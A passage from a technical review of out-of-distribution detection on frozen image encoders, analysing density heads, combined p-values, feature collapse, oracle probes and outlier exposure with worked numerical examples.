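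But the encoder is only part of the explanation. Nearest neighbours reaches an AUROC of 0.867 on corrupted images with the same DINOv2 features, so the features still held a good deal of information about corruption that the density model did not capture. Bhuyan calls the 0.867 a collapse, but "weakened" would be more accurate. Similarly, nearest neighbours raises AUROC from 0.762 to 0.970 for ResNet-50 on house numbers. The most likely real gap in an encoder's features is ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, since two very different scoring methods both end up near 0.77.

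### How training for invariance removes a signal

DINOv2 learns by comparing different crops of the same image. A student network processes one crop and a teacher network, which is a running average of earlier students, processes another. Each outputs a set of probabilities, s for the student and t for the teacher, and training minimises

−Σ_i t_i log s_i

Training randomly changes the colours of the crops and blurs some of them. The loss is low when the student's output matches the teacher's. A feature that responds to blur makes the two outputs differ, so training tends to suppress it.

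A single feature shows the effect. Let z = a·c + b·s, where c stands for an image's content and s now stands for its sharpness. Two views of one image share c but have independently drawn values of s, so the average squared difference between their features is

2b² × Var(s)

Making the views agree pushes b towards 0, while other parts of the objective, such as a term that spreads features apart, keep a from shrinking too. Once b is 0, a blurred image has the same feature as its sharp original, and no head can tell them apart. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a related general result in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. Under certain conditions, such training recovers the content that the random changes leave alone, separately from the style they alter. In real networks, training removes only some of the style information,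 which would explain why nearest neighbours still works fairly well on DINOv2.

The best evidence that these random changes matter comes from an experiment on CLIP-type models. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen encoders to recover how an image had been processed. On ImageNet images, the classifiers for some caption-trained encoders identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2. The researchers then trained a CLIP-type model with and without DINOv2's colour changes and blurring. Adding these changes made the processing much harder for a linear classifier to recover. Other factors also affect these traces, since SigLIP has weaker traces of JPEG compression than other caption-trained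 models even though it was trained without such heavy changes.

These traces are also relevant to Bitterwolf and colleagues' warning about images resized with different interpolation methods. Ramos and colleagues could identify the interpolation method from the best encoders' features with accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance, so a head on frozen features could learn this irrelevant cue. Cameras also leave traces in the features. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph in CLIP's feature space, 70% came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. A nearest-neighbour detector on CLIP may therefore react to a new camera even if the scenes are familiar.

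DINOv2's designers wanted it to be invariant to corruption. The paper that introduced the encoder, *DINOv2* (2023), reports a corruption error of 42.7 for a linear classifier on the base model, compared with 56.6 for the original DINO. If the classifier and the detector use the same frozen encoder, the classifier may well be right about a blurred image of a dog that the detector accepts. Accepting that image is riskier when the detector screens inputs for a different model that handles blur less well.

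### Predicting the gaps from familiar images

A team choosing an encoder may not yet have OOD images to test which kinds of shift the encoder misses. For this situation, Bhuyan proposes two diagnostics computed from ID images.

**Class structure** measures how much the log densities of ID images differ between classes:

η² = (variation between class averages) / (total variation)

η² is the variation in log density between classes divided by the total variation, both measured as sums of squared deviations from the overall mean. Suppose two images of one class have log densities of 10 and 12, and two of another have 14 and 16. The class averages are 11 and 15 and the overall mean is 13, so the variation between classes is 16, the total is 20, and η² is 0.8. A high value is supposed to show that the density model captures fine distinctions between classes and so should detect new classes. The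 diagnostic needs class labels, although the detector itself does not.

**Corruption response** is the average drop in log density, Δμ, when the ID images are blurred and given random noise. A large drop should predict good detection of covariate shift.

| Model | η² | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Δμ | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, rescaled | 0.096 | 0.841 | 282 | 0.907 |
| CLIP, raw | 0.133 | 0.830 | 180 | 0.887 |
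| DINOv2, rescaled | 0.243 | 0.963 | 81 | 0.568 |
| DINOv2, raw | 0.154 | 0.964 | 93 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, rescaled | 0.109 | 0.770 | 4,171 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, raw | 0.071 | 0.697 | 691 | 0.926 |

The rank correlation between η² and AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.771. Between Δμ and AUROC on corrupted images it is a perfect 1.0.

Both figures are based on six models. If η² were unrelated to detection, about 5% of random orderings would still give a correlation of at least 0.771. Only one in 720 would order all six perfectly, but the six models come from only three encoders, and the two versions of each encoder rank ID images very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.92. Three encoders would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

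The success of Δμ is also less surprising because CIFAR-10C itself contains several kinds of noise and blur. Bhuyan acknowledges that the test may not generalize to shifts such as weather, and recommends using corruptions that suit the application. Δμ is also hard to compare across encoders, because it is a raw difference in log density, which tends to be larger for encoders with more features. Computing the AUROC between clean and corrupted validation images would put all encoders on one scale with little extra work.

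Neither diagnostic explains the results on house numbers. Bhuyan argues that a low η² predicts sensitivity to this kind of domain change, but the raw ResNet-50 model has both the lowest η² and the lowest AUROC on house numbers, 0.737.

### Taking the lowest p-value

Since nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, Bhuyan runs all three encoders and lets the most unusual result decide. The combined detector, EncMin2L, works in five steps:

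1. Convert each model's log density into a p-value, the share of ID validation images whose log density is at least as low.
2. For each encoder, keep the lower of the p-values from the raw and rescaled versions.
3. Recalibrate it, by finding the share of ID validation images for which this lower value is at least as small.
4. Take the lowest of the three encoders' results.
5. Flag the image if that number is below a threshold set on ID validation images.

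Step 3 is needed because the lower of two p-values is too small on average. For two independent p-values, the chance that at least one is below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Without recalibration, an encoder whose two versions agreed less on ID images would raise more false alarms than the others.

Suppose a noisy image gets p-values of 0.20 from CLIP, 0.60 from DINOv2 and 0.004 from ResNet-50. The combined score is the minimum, 0.004, whereas the average would be an unremarkable 0.27. Taking the minimum is known as Tippett's test. The usual alternative is Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together. If the tests are independent, the overall p-value for this image is 1.2% with Tippett's test and 1.8% with Fisher's method. If all three p-values were 0.05, Tippett's test would give 14% and Fisher's method 0.6%. Tippett's test is therefore a better fit when the encoders specialise,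 and Fisher's method when they tend to agree.

The minimum doesn't show which encoder produced it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard detectors give heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of OOD input, which makes it hard to tell from one number whether to discard an image, clean it up or retrain the model. Storing all three p-values takes almost no memory and would give an operator a hint. For example, a low value from ResNet-50 alone would suggest corruption.

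### What the guarantee is worth

Bhuyan proves that the combined detector catches at least as large a share of OOD inputs as its best member. This follows because the minimum of the encoders' p-values is never higher than any one of them, so whenever one falls below the threshold τ, the minimum does too.

This compares the detectors at the same τ, where the combination also raises more false alarms. With three independent tests and τ = 5%, the share of ID images flagged is

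1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

To keep false alarms at 5% overall, each encoder would need a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7%, if their scores were independent. The scores on ID images are weakly correlated, between 0.17 and 0.39, so the right rate is slightly higher. Setting the threshold on validation images accounts for this correlation. But at the stricter cut-off, the guarantee no longer covers the comparison that matters, which is with the best encoder used alone at 5%.

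The loss can be large. Suppose one encoder's scores are normally distributed and an OOD shift moves them by two standard deviations, while the other two encoders do not respond to the shift. Alone, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the useful encoder catches 64% of the OOD inputs. In the combination, where each encoder runs at 1.7%, it catches 45%, and chance alarms from the other two bring the total to 47%. Either of the unresponsive encoders alone would catch 5%. The combination therefore catches 17 percentage points less than the useful encoder alone, but it protects against picking an encoder that misses the shift.

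Bhuyan's results show the same trade-off. FPR95 is the right measure here, because it fixes false alarms at 5%.

| OOD data | Best single head, AUROC | EncMin2L, AUROC | Best single head, FPR95 | EncMin2L, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.977 (CLIP) | 0.951 | 13.9% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.964 (DINOv2) | 0.942 | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.981 (ResNet-50) | 0.963 | 9.0% | 19.5% |

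EncMin2L is the only method compared that reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on all three sets, and it scores at least 0.999 on textures and faces. But it misses about twice as many house numbers and corrupted images as the best single encoder for each. Removing one encoder at a time confirms that each catches shifts the other two tend to miss. AUROC falls to 0.829 on house numbers without CLIP, to 0.830 on CIFAR-100 without DINOv2, and to 0.834 on corrupted images without ResNet-50. Each time, AUROC on the other sets rises slightly or stays the same, as expected with a less strict cut-off.

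Combining the encoders works less well when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. On house numbers, EncMin2L scores 0.806, below both CLIP's head alone (0.903) and nearest neighbours on DINOv2 (0.881). On CIFAR-10, it scores 0.892, below the 0.930 of nearest neighbours on DINOv2. Bhuyan did not test corrupted images in this setting.

### Heads larger than their encoders

The six diffusion models are hard to call small, since they have 285 million parameters in total. The three encoders together have about 198 million, according to the sizes that Ramos and colleagues list. The two heads on ResNet-50 account for 236 million parameters, nine times as many as ResNet-50 itself, because Bhuyan makes each head's hidden layers twice as wide as its feature vector.

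Bhuyan compares the heads' size with that of a single diffusion model trained on all three feature vectors joined into one. That model needed 647 million parameters to do reasonably well, and a narrower version scored only 0.617 on CIFAR-100. But simpler detectors are a more demanding comparison. The three encoders' features for all 50,000 training images come to 166 million numbers, so a nearest-neighbour detector that stored them all would take less memory than the heads. Covariance matrices for the three encoders would take about 5 million numbers.

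The minimum rule works with any score that can be turned into a p-value, but Bhuyan applies it only to diffusion models. Nearest neighbours scores at least 0.976 on house numbers and CIFAR-100 with DINOv2, and 0.936 on corrupted images with ResNet-50, so combining the two is an obvious test. Until someone runs it, the results support using several encoders but give little reason to put diffusion heads on them.

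### Encoders trained on a single domain

An encoder can also lose a signal because that signal never varied in its training data. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study classifiers trained on a single domain, such as stained tissue or satellite images. In a tissue dataset, every image looks like a tissue slide, so that look doesn't help the classifier tell tissue types apart, and training doesn't push the encoder to preserve it. They call the resulting loss domain-sensitivity collapse.

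A linear model shows why. Let x = y·a + s, where the class y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction and s is variation unrelated to the class. The encoder computes Ax, and training penalises large weights in A. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best A ignores those directions. If an image from another domain differs from the ID data by some δ at right angles to a, then Aδ = 0 and its features look like those of ID data.

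To measure collapse in real networks, Yang, Kar and colleagues compute the effective rank of the features:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

where q_i is the share of the variance along principal direction i. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, the effective rank is k. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets. With six classes of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2, and with 67 classes of food it was 65.3. On six of the eight datasets it was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of waste, which vary a lot within each class.

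The signal is suppressed but not entirely gone. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six most collapsed datasets, images from other domains still extended further outside the main class directions than ID images did. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to low-variance directions, beats energy by a wide margin in the table below. The table's figures are averages over the eight datasets, and FPR95 counts OOD images as positives, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

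| Encoder | Score | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | Energy | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | Mahalanobis | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, frozen | Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
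| DINOv2, teacher-guided | Mahalanobis | 21.5% | 64.2% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on one domain raises its error on other domains from 1.1% to 22.3%, which is a strong argument for freezing it. However, the frozen encoder is worse than the fine-tuned one at detecting new classes within the domain, and none of the encoders detects them well.

The teacher-guided rows show Yang, Kar and colleagues' remedy. During training, a frozen DINOv2 also processes each image. The method subtracts the mean from DINOv2's features and removes the directions that separate the class averages, which leaves a vector u that reflects domain and style more than class. A small extra network h then has to predict the direction of u from the features z of the classifier being trained:

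loss = cross-entropy + λ × [1 − cos(h(z), u)]

with λ = 1. The classifier can do this only if its features keep some of the information in u. After training, both DINOv2 and h are discarded, so the method adds nothing to the cost of running the classifier. It helps a fine-tuned DINOv2 much less than a ResNet-50, probably because the teacher and the student start from the same features.

### When a new encoder is the only cure

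The same group had already found a simpler remedy than retraining. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang, Kar and colleagues left the fine-tuned classifier unchanged and placed a filter in front of it. The filter computes nearest-neighbour distances on frozen DINOv2 features, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. Images that pass go to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own features. Averaged over ten datasets, the filter cut the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour detector on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, and left its result on new classes almost unchanged. The two papers average over different datasets, so this doesn't prove that the filter beats teacher-guided training, but the gap is large. The filter does require running a second encoder at test time.

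The filter depends on clean training data. In the rock dataset, odd images such as a photograph of a marble countertop pushed the threshold so high that FPR95 on other domains was still 52.5%. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered FPR95 to 27.9%.

Using earlier layers of the same encoder may avoid the need for a second encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) examined a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones in its last layer but were more clearly separate in layers 4 and 7. The paper's method trains a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers to describe each feature vector using a few active units. It then measures how closely an image's active units match the average for its predicted class. Adding earlier layers to the last one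 improved AUROC on every test set. A nearest-neighbour detector on the raw activations gained even more from the extra layers but still scored lower. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) chooses which layers to combine without any OOD data, and reports gains of up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks over other training-free methods.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features in every layer the detector can read, only a new or retrained encoder will help. A poor AUROC from one head on the last layer doesn't prove this, as the nearest-neighbour results on DINOv2 show. If the features do lack the signal, adding a second frozen encoder is usually easier than retraining, because the original model's predictions stay the same. Teacher-guided training makes more sense on a device with room for only one network, but it changes the classifier, which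 then needs testing again. In Yang, Kar and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose on five of eight datasets but fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses.

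## How well a probe does when it is shown the outliers

A low AUROC can mean that the frozen features lack the necessary information or that the score fails to use it, and the AUROC alone does not show which. To try to tell these apart, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, train a linear head on the test outliers themselves and treat its AUROC as a stand-in for the best that any detector could do with those features.

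The experiment supports a broader claim that detectors built on supervised classifiers measure the wrong thing. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features are from the training features, and maximum softmax probability measures the classifier's confidence in its choice among the known classes. The extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gives the experiments in full.

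### Unfamiliar inputs that look ordinary

The simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classifies 95% of test images correctly. When Li and colleagues showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training did not reward the network for telling dogs from cats, and the features it learned to tell cats from vehicles apparently respond to dogs as well.

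The paper does not report a linear probe for the dogs, so the features may still hold a difference between dogs and cats that Mahalanobis distance missed. The 0.537 result comes from that formula alone. The dogs overlap the cats almost entirely in a plot of the first two principal components, but two components show little of a 512-number vector.

Scores based on the classifier's confidence fail in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any single label, even though these photographs are in-distribution. Confidence scores separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also assigned as much confidence to pictures of striped textures as to ImageNet images. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

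A language example is less convincing. BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its pairs is a mistake only if the goal is to detect any change of source, even one the classifier can handle.

### The oracle probe

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and a small and a base vision transformer (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). They used three OOD sets. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals. ImageNet-OOD, the hardest, contains images from classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection that do not overlap in meaning with ImageNet-1K's classes.

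For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then measured its AUROC on held-out examples of both. They call this classifier the oracle because a real detector would not have the test outliers in advance. It has the same form as the linear head described earlier, and is trained and tested on the same kind of outlier.

They then compared the oracle with Mahalanobis distance on all the features, and with Mahalanobis distance on a subset of directions chosen to suit the OOD set. This divides the shortfall of the ordinary Mahalanobis score into three parts:

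- **Indistinguishable features:** 1 − AUROC of the oracle.
- **Irrelevant features:** AUROC on the chosen directions − AUROC on all the features.
- **Other error:** AUROC of the oracle − AUROC on the chosen directions.

Suppose Mahalanobis distance scores 0.75, or 0.86 when restricted to the chosen directions, and the oracle scores 0.92. Mahalanobis distance then falls 0.25 short of a perfect score of 1. Indistinguishable features account for 0.08 of that shortfall (1 − 0.92), irrelevant features for 0.11 (0.86 − 0.75), and other error for 0.06 (0.92 − 0.86).

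A nonlinear head could in principle exceed a linear oracle, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call the first part of the error irreducible and write that no feature-based method can remove it. For example, suppose that in one dimension the ID features follow N(0,1), half the outliers follow N(6,1) and the other half follow N(−6,1). Any linear score ranks one half of the outliers almost perfectly and the other half almost entirely wrongly, so the oracle's AUROC is 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scores 0.99998 with no training on outliers, so the supposedly irreducible error of 0.5 comes from the choice of a linear probe.

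Real features have hundreds of dimensions, which makes a linear separation easier to find. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared linear probes with small nonlinear networks on frozen encoders for materials. Over 264 combinations of encoder, task and shift, the linear probe averaged 0.543 and the nonlinear one 0.542, and their results correlated at 0.971. This is some reassurance that a linear probe misses little, but most of those shifts were nearly undetectable for both, so a nonlinear probe had little chance to do better. Nobody has reported the same check on Li and colleagues' image features.

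### Irrelevant features

Li and colleagues chose the directions by pooling the ID and OOD features and computing their principal components. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers.

Pooling the two groups favours directions that separate them. With equal numbers of ID and OOD features, the pooled variance along a direction is

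(average variance within the two groups) + (gap between their means)² / 4

A direction with a variance of 0.2 within each group would normally rank low. If the two means are 3 apart along it, its pooled variance is 2.45, and it may move into the first 32 components. This selection therefore needs the outliers, as the oracle does.

Mahalanobis distance already rescales each direction by its variance, so it may seem odd that extra directions do so much harm. The reason is that random variation adds up. Suppose that, after rescaling, the ID features follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and the outliers have the same spread but a mean five standard deviations away in one direction. For ID inputs, the squared distance averages 768 and typically varies by about 39. The shift adds only 25 to the average:

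| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all 768 directions | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance, 32 directions including the shifted one | 0.96 |
| Linear head trained on these outliers | 0.9998 |
| Mahalanobis distance, 32 directions without the shifted one | 0.50 |

The features in this example separate the two groups almost perfectly, but a score that has to watch every direction at once hardly notices.

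Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM both discount some feature directions using only ID data, and ViM combines a feature residual with the logits. On ImageNet-OOD, they gave the vision transformers little or no improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Adaloglou and colleagues found that the relative distance helped a lot on CLIP features, so this result depends on the encoder.

Fitting the ID data more closely does not necessarily help either. Li and colleagues modelled ResNet-50's features with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. As the model's fit to the ID data got worse, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi, and later Di Salvo and colleagues, found useful evidence in low-variance directions, which the measured covariance emphasises. The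 better weighting evidently depends on the outliers.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how this can happen. If the ID data follow N(0,1) and the outliers follow N(2,1), ranking inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A Gaussian whose mean lies far to the left fits the ID data very poorly, but it gives an AUROC of 0.921 because it assigns higher density to smaller values. If the outliers instead follow N(−2,1), the true density still gives 0.855, while the misplaced Gaussian gives 0.079.

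### Why the selection does not transfer

On ViT-S/16, using the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Components chosen for one of the other sets also lowered performance on the sets they weren't chosen for. The directions that matter depend on the particular outliers and can't be identified from ID data alone.

This is the central difficulty for a head trained on known outliers. A linear head with one output makes an even narrower selection than 32 components, because it keeps a single direction. In the 768-dimensional example, the best head for outlier set A scores inputs along the line from the ID mean to A's mean. Suppose set B's mean is also five standard deviations from the ID mean, but the angle between the two shifts is θ. The head's AUROC on B is

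AUROC = Φ(5 cos θ / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the angle:

| cos θ | Head trained on A, tested on B | Mahalanobis distance on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The head does better whenever the cosine exceeds about 0.13, so the two kinds of outlier need to be only modestly similar. But two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, which puts the head close to chance. Training on outliers therefore helps only if real kinds of outlier have enough in common, which we can't determine from geometry alone.

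Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra outlier class containing cups and skyscrapers, and tested it on the rest of CIFAR-100. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Fort and colleagues' 0.987 from ten images corresponds to the first row of the table because their training and test outliers came from the same classes.

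### Outlier exposure and the classifier's accuracy

Li and colleagues also tested the original form of outlier exposure, which trains the whole classifier. They used a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and TIN-597, a set of images from 597 ImageNet classes, as the auxiliary data. Detection improved on most sets with new classes, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

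Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes. These were CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption and photographs from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. They attribute this to training the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of photographs, which conflicts with classifying unusual pictures of known objects correctly.

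A separate head on a frozen model avoids this damage because the classifier does not change. The conflict can still cause false alarms, because a head trained to reject photographs from other sources may flag a blurred truck that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Freezing the model also does not help with the transfer problem, and may make it worse, because the encoder cannot learn features that several kinds of outlier share.

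### Larger models and more data

Larger encoders reduce both kinds of error, but slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models. Even with the largest, a DINOv2 ViT-G/14 pretrained on 142 million images, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. The best of six standard scores was well below the oracle, and choosing components to suit the outliers closed much of that gap.

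Error rates also remained high. With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 56.2% on the giant DINOv2. Using the largest logit instead gave 80.4% and 44.8%. Even the best of these combinations would accept almost half of the new-class images.

Some of the apparent benefit of more pretraining may come from training on the outlier classes. In a comparison of 54 models, detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but the relationship weakened above about 75% accuracy. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, with almost no change in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so those encoders had already trained on the "unfamiliar" classes. This helps if the same classes appear in deployment, but the higher AUROC is little evidence of how well the models would detect classes missing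 from the pretraining data.

More ID data can make one kind of detector worse. Li and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen ResNet-18 features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how uncertain its weights were given the data. Several plausible sets of weights should disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which makes those inputs detectable. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights shrank, and detection got worse until it approached that of an ordinary linear layer. The extra data reduced the uncertainty in the weights without adding information about any class beyond those three.

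### Encoders trained without class labels

One reply is that the argument applies mainly to supervised classifiers, as the published title, *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, suggests. All four networks in the main experiment learned from ImageNet's labels. Training without labels does not push an encoder to discard the difference between cats and dogs just because an ID dataset contains only cats. The frozen DINOv3 results of Barkley and colleagues show how well such encoders now do without outliers or fine-tuning.

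This reply addresses indistinguishable features better than irrelevant ones. An encoder that keeps more information about an image gives a detector more differences to find, but also more directions that may be irrelevant. If the ID data contain dogs photographed outdoors, the features may record breed, pose, lighting and background. ID images alone do not determine which of these changes should make a new image count as unfamiliar.

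Recent results on hard images support that reservation. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds its OOD test from images inside ImageNet's own validation set. Among supervised classifiers and linear classifiers on frozen encoders, the best FPR95 was 64.4%, from the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 with a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance. ResNet-50 was the worst, at 80.2%. Without an oracle probe on the same images, it is unclear how much of the 64.4% is due to the features. On other benchmarks, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also finds a gap between a probe that has seen the outliers and detectors that have not.

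### Calibrating the boundary

Abrahao (2026) argues in *GEODE* that outlier exposure works by calibrating the boundary around the ID data, so the training outliers need not cover every kind of outlier that appears later. On this account, a training outlier is useful because it lies just outside the ID classes, and one such outlier can stand in for many others.

The argument begins with measurements on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Abrahao compared how far different features lie from the overall mean, relative to ID features, and how closely their direction matches the nearest class mean:

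| Features | Relative distance from the overall mean | Cosine with the nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Training outliers (TIN-597) | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| Near-OOD test images | 0.836 | 0.719 |
| Far-OOD test images | 0.761 | 0.699 |

Training outliers and near-OOD images closely match in their average distance from the mean and their average closeness to a class mean. In a 512-dimensional space, two groups of outliers can match on both averages and still differ from the ID data in opposite directions. The measurements are consistent with a shared boundary, but they do not show that a head trained on one group would recognise the other.

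Abrahao then sorted the training outliers by cosine and trained with one group at a time:

| Cosine of the training outliers | Number | Near-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0 | 0.880 | 95.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 0.888 | 87.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 0.940 | 93.7% |
| 0.85 to 1 | 13,035 | 0.945 | 94.4% |
| All | 29,850 | 0.941 | 94.2% |

The closest outliers alone work as well as the full set, and the most distant barely help. However, the most distant group has only about a tenth as many images as the closest, so, as Abrahao acknowledges, the test cannot fully separate the effect of closeness from that of sample size. The middle group is nearly as good as the closest, so the results do not support the stronger claim that the closest outliers drive almost all of the gain. The two tables also disagree. The group sizes imply an average cosine of at least 0.757,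 not 0.714, so the measurements must differ in some way.

GEODE itself is a training method meant to reproduce the effect without real outliers. It makes artificial features by shuffling each of the 512 values among the images in a batch, which breaks up the combinations that define a class. Training then pushes the length of each artificial feature towards

t = s² × α × r

where s is its cosine with the nearest class mean, r is the average length of ID features and α is 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the energy score's near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.923. Nearest neighbours fell from 0.906 to 0.890. With maximum softmax probability, GEODE reached 0.903 and real outliers reached 0.949. On ImageNet-200, GEODE lowered that score's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.823.

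The CIFAR-10 gain shows that a network can improve without seeing anything like the future outliers. It is weaker evidence for the boundary explanation, because the artificial features do not land where the real training outliers do. Even a feature pointing exactly at a class mean has a target length of only 20% of the ID average. The shuffled features have an average cosine of 0.096, which gives a target length of about 0.2%. The real training outliers are at 83%, though that figure measures distance from the overall mean.

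The method also doesn't carry over to a frozen encoder as it stands, because it works by changing the lengths of features. One could train a separate head on the shuffled features, but it would need a curved boundary. It would also need outliers on every side of the ID data, because the ideal discriminator's output is undefined wherever neither ID data nor training outliers occur (Bitterwolf et al.).

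### A result that points the other way

The best evidence for the importance of resemblance comes from *GEODE* as well. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Abrahao reports the two near-OOD test sets separately, using maximum softmax probability:

| Training | AUROC against CIFAR-10 | AUROC against TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| Outlier exposure, TIN-597 | 0.774 | 0.999 |
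| Outlier exposure, Places365 | 0.751 | 0.952 |
| GEODE, no real outliers | 0.785 | 0.824 |

TIN-597 and TinyImageNet have no classes in common, but both come from ImageNet. Training on TIN-597 makes detection of TinyImageNet almost perfect but does not improve detection of CIFAR-10. Outliers from Places365, a collection of scenes, also greatly improve detection of TinyImageNet but make detection of CIFAR-10 slightly worse. If outlier exposure simply calibrated a boundary around CIFAR-100, detection should have improved on both test sets.

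A likely explanation is that the network learned to recognise a dataset's style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images come from the same web collection, so a cue that separates CIFAR-like images from other photographs does not help tell the two datasets apart. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns of this problem in general, and Abrahao calls the TinyImageNet result a distributional shortcut. The sorted-outlier experiment on CIFAR-10 may have the same weakness, because the standard benchmark includes TinyImageNet in the near-OOD average and the paper does not report CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet separately.

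### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

The two accounts lead to different predictions for outliers that are equally close to the ID data but of different kinds. If the boundary calibration account is right, training the head on one kind should improve detection of the others about as much as training on them directly. If the coverage account is right, the gain should shrink as the test outliers become less like the training outliers, even when both are close to the ID data.

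Testing this requires several outlier sets with the same number of images and a similar distribution of distances from the ID classes. A head would train on each set and face all of them in the test, alongside a closed-form score that uses no outliers. An oracle trained on each test set gives the natural scale:

share of the gap closed = (AUROC of the transferred head − AUROC without outliers) / (AUROC of the oracle − AUROC without outliers)

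If a score without outliers reaches 0.80, the oracle 0.95 and the transferred head 0.92, the head has closed 80% of the gap between the first two. A negative share means training on the wrong outliers made detection worse. High shares between dissimilar outlier sets would support the boundary account, whereas finding them only between similar sets would support coverage. The comparison should include both linear and curved heads, because a linear head could fail even if the boundary account is right.

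The training and test outliers would also have to come from different sources. Otherwise, the probe could detect the test outliers by a style they share with the training outliers, without having learned the boundary between ID data and outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a suitable split, training only on the group of outlier datasets that it doesn't test on. Drawing the training outliers from the same source as the ID data would also help, because the probe couldn't then use style to tell the two apart.

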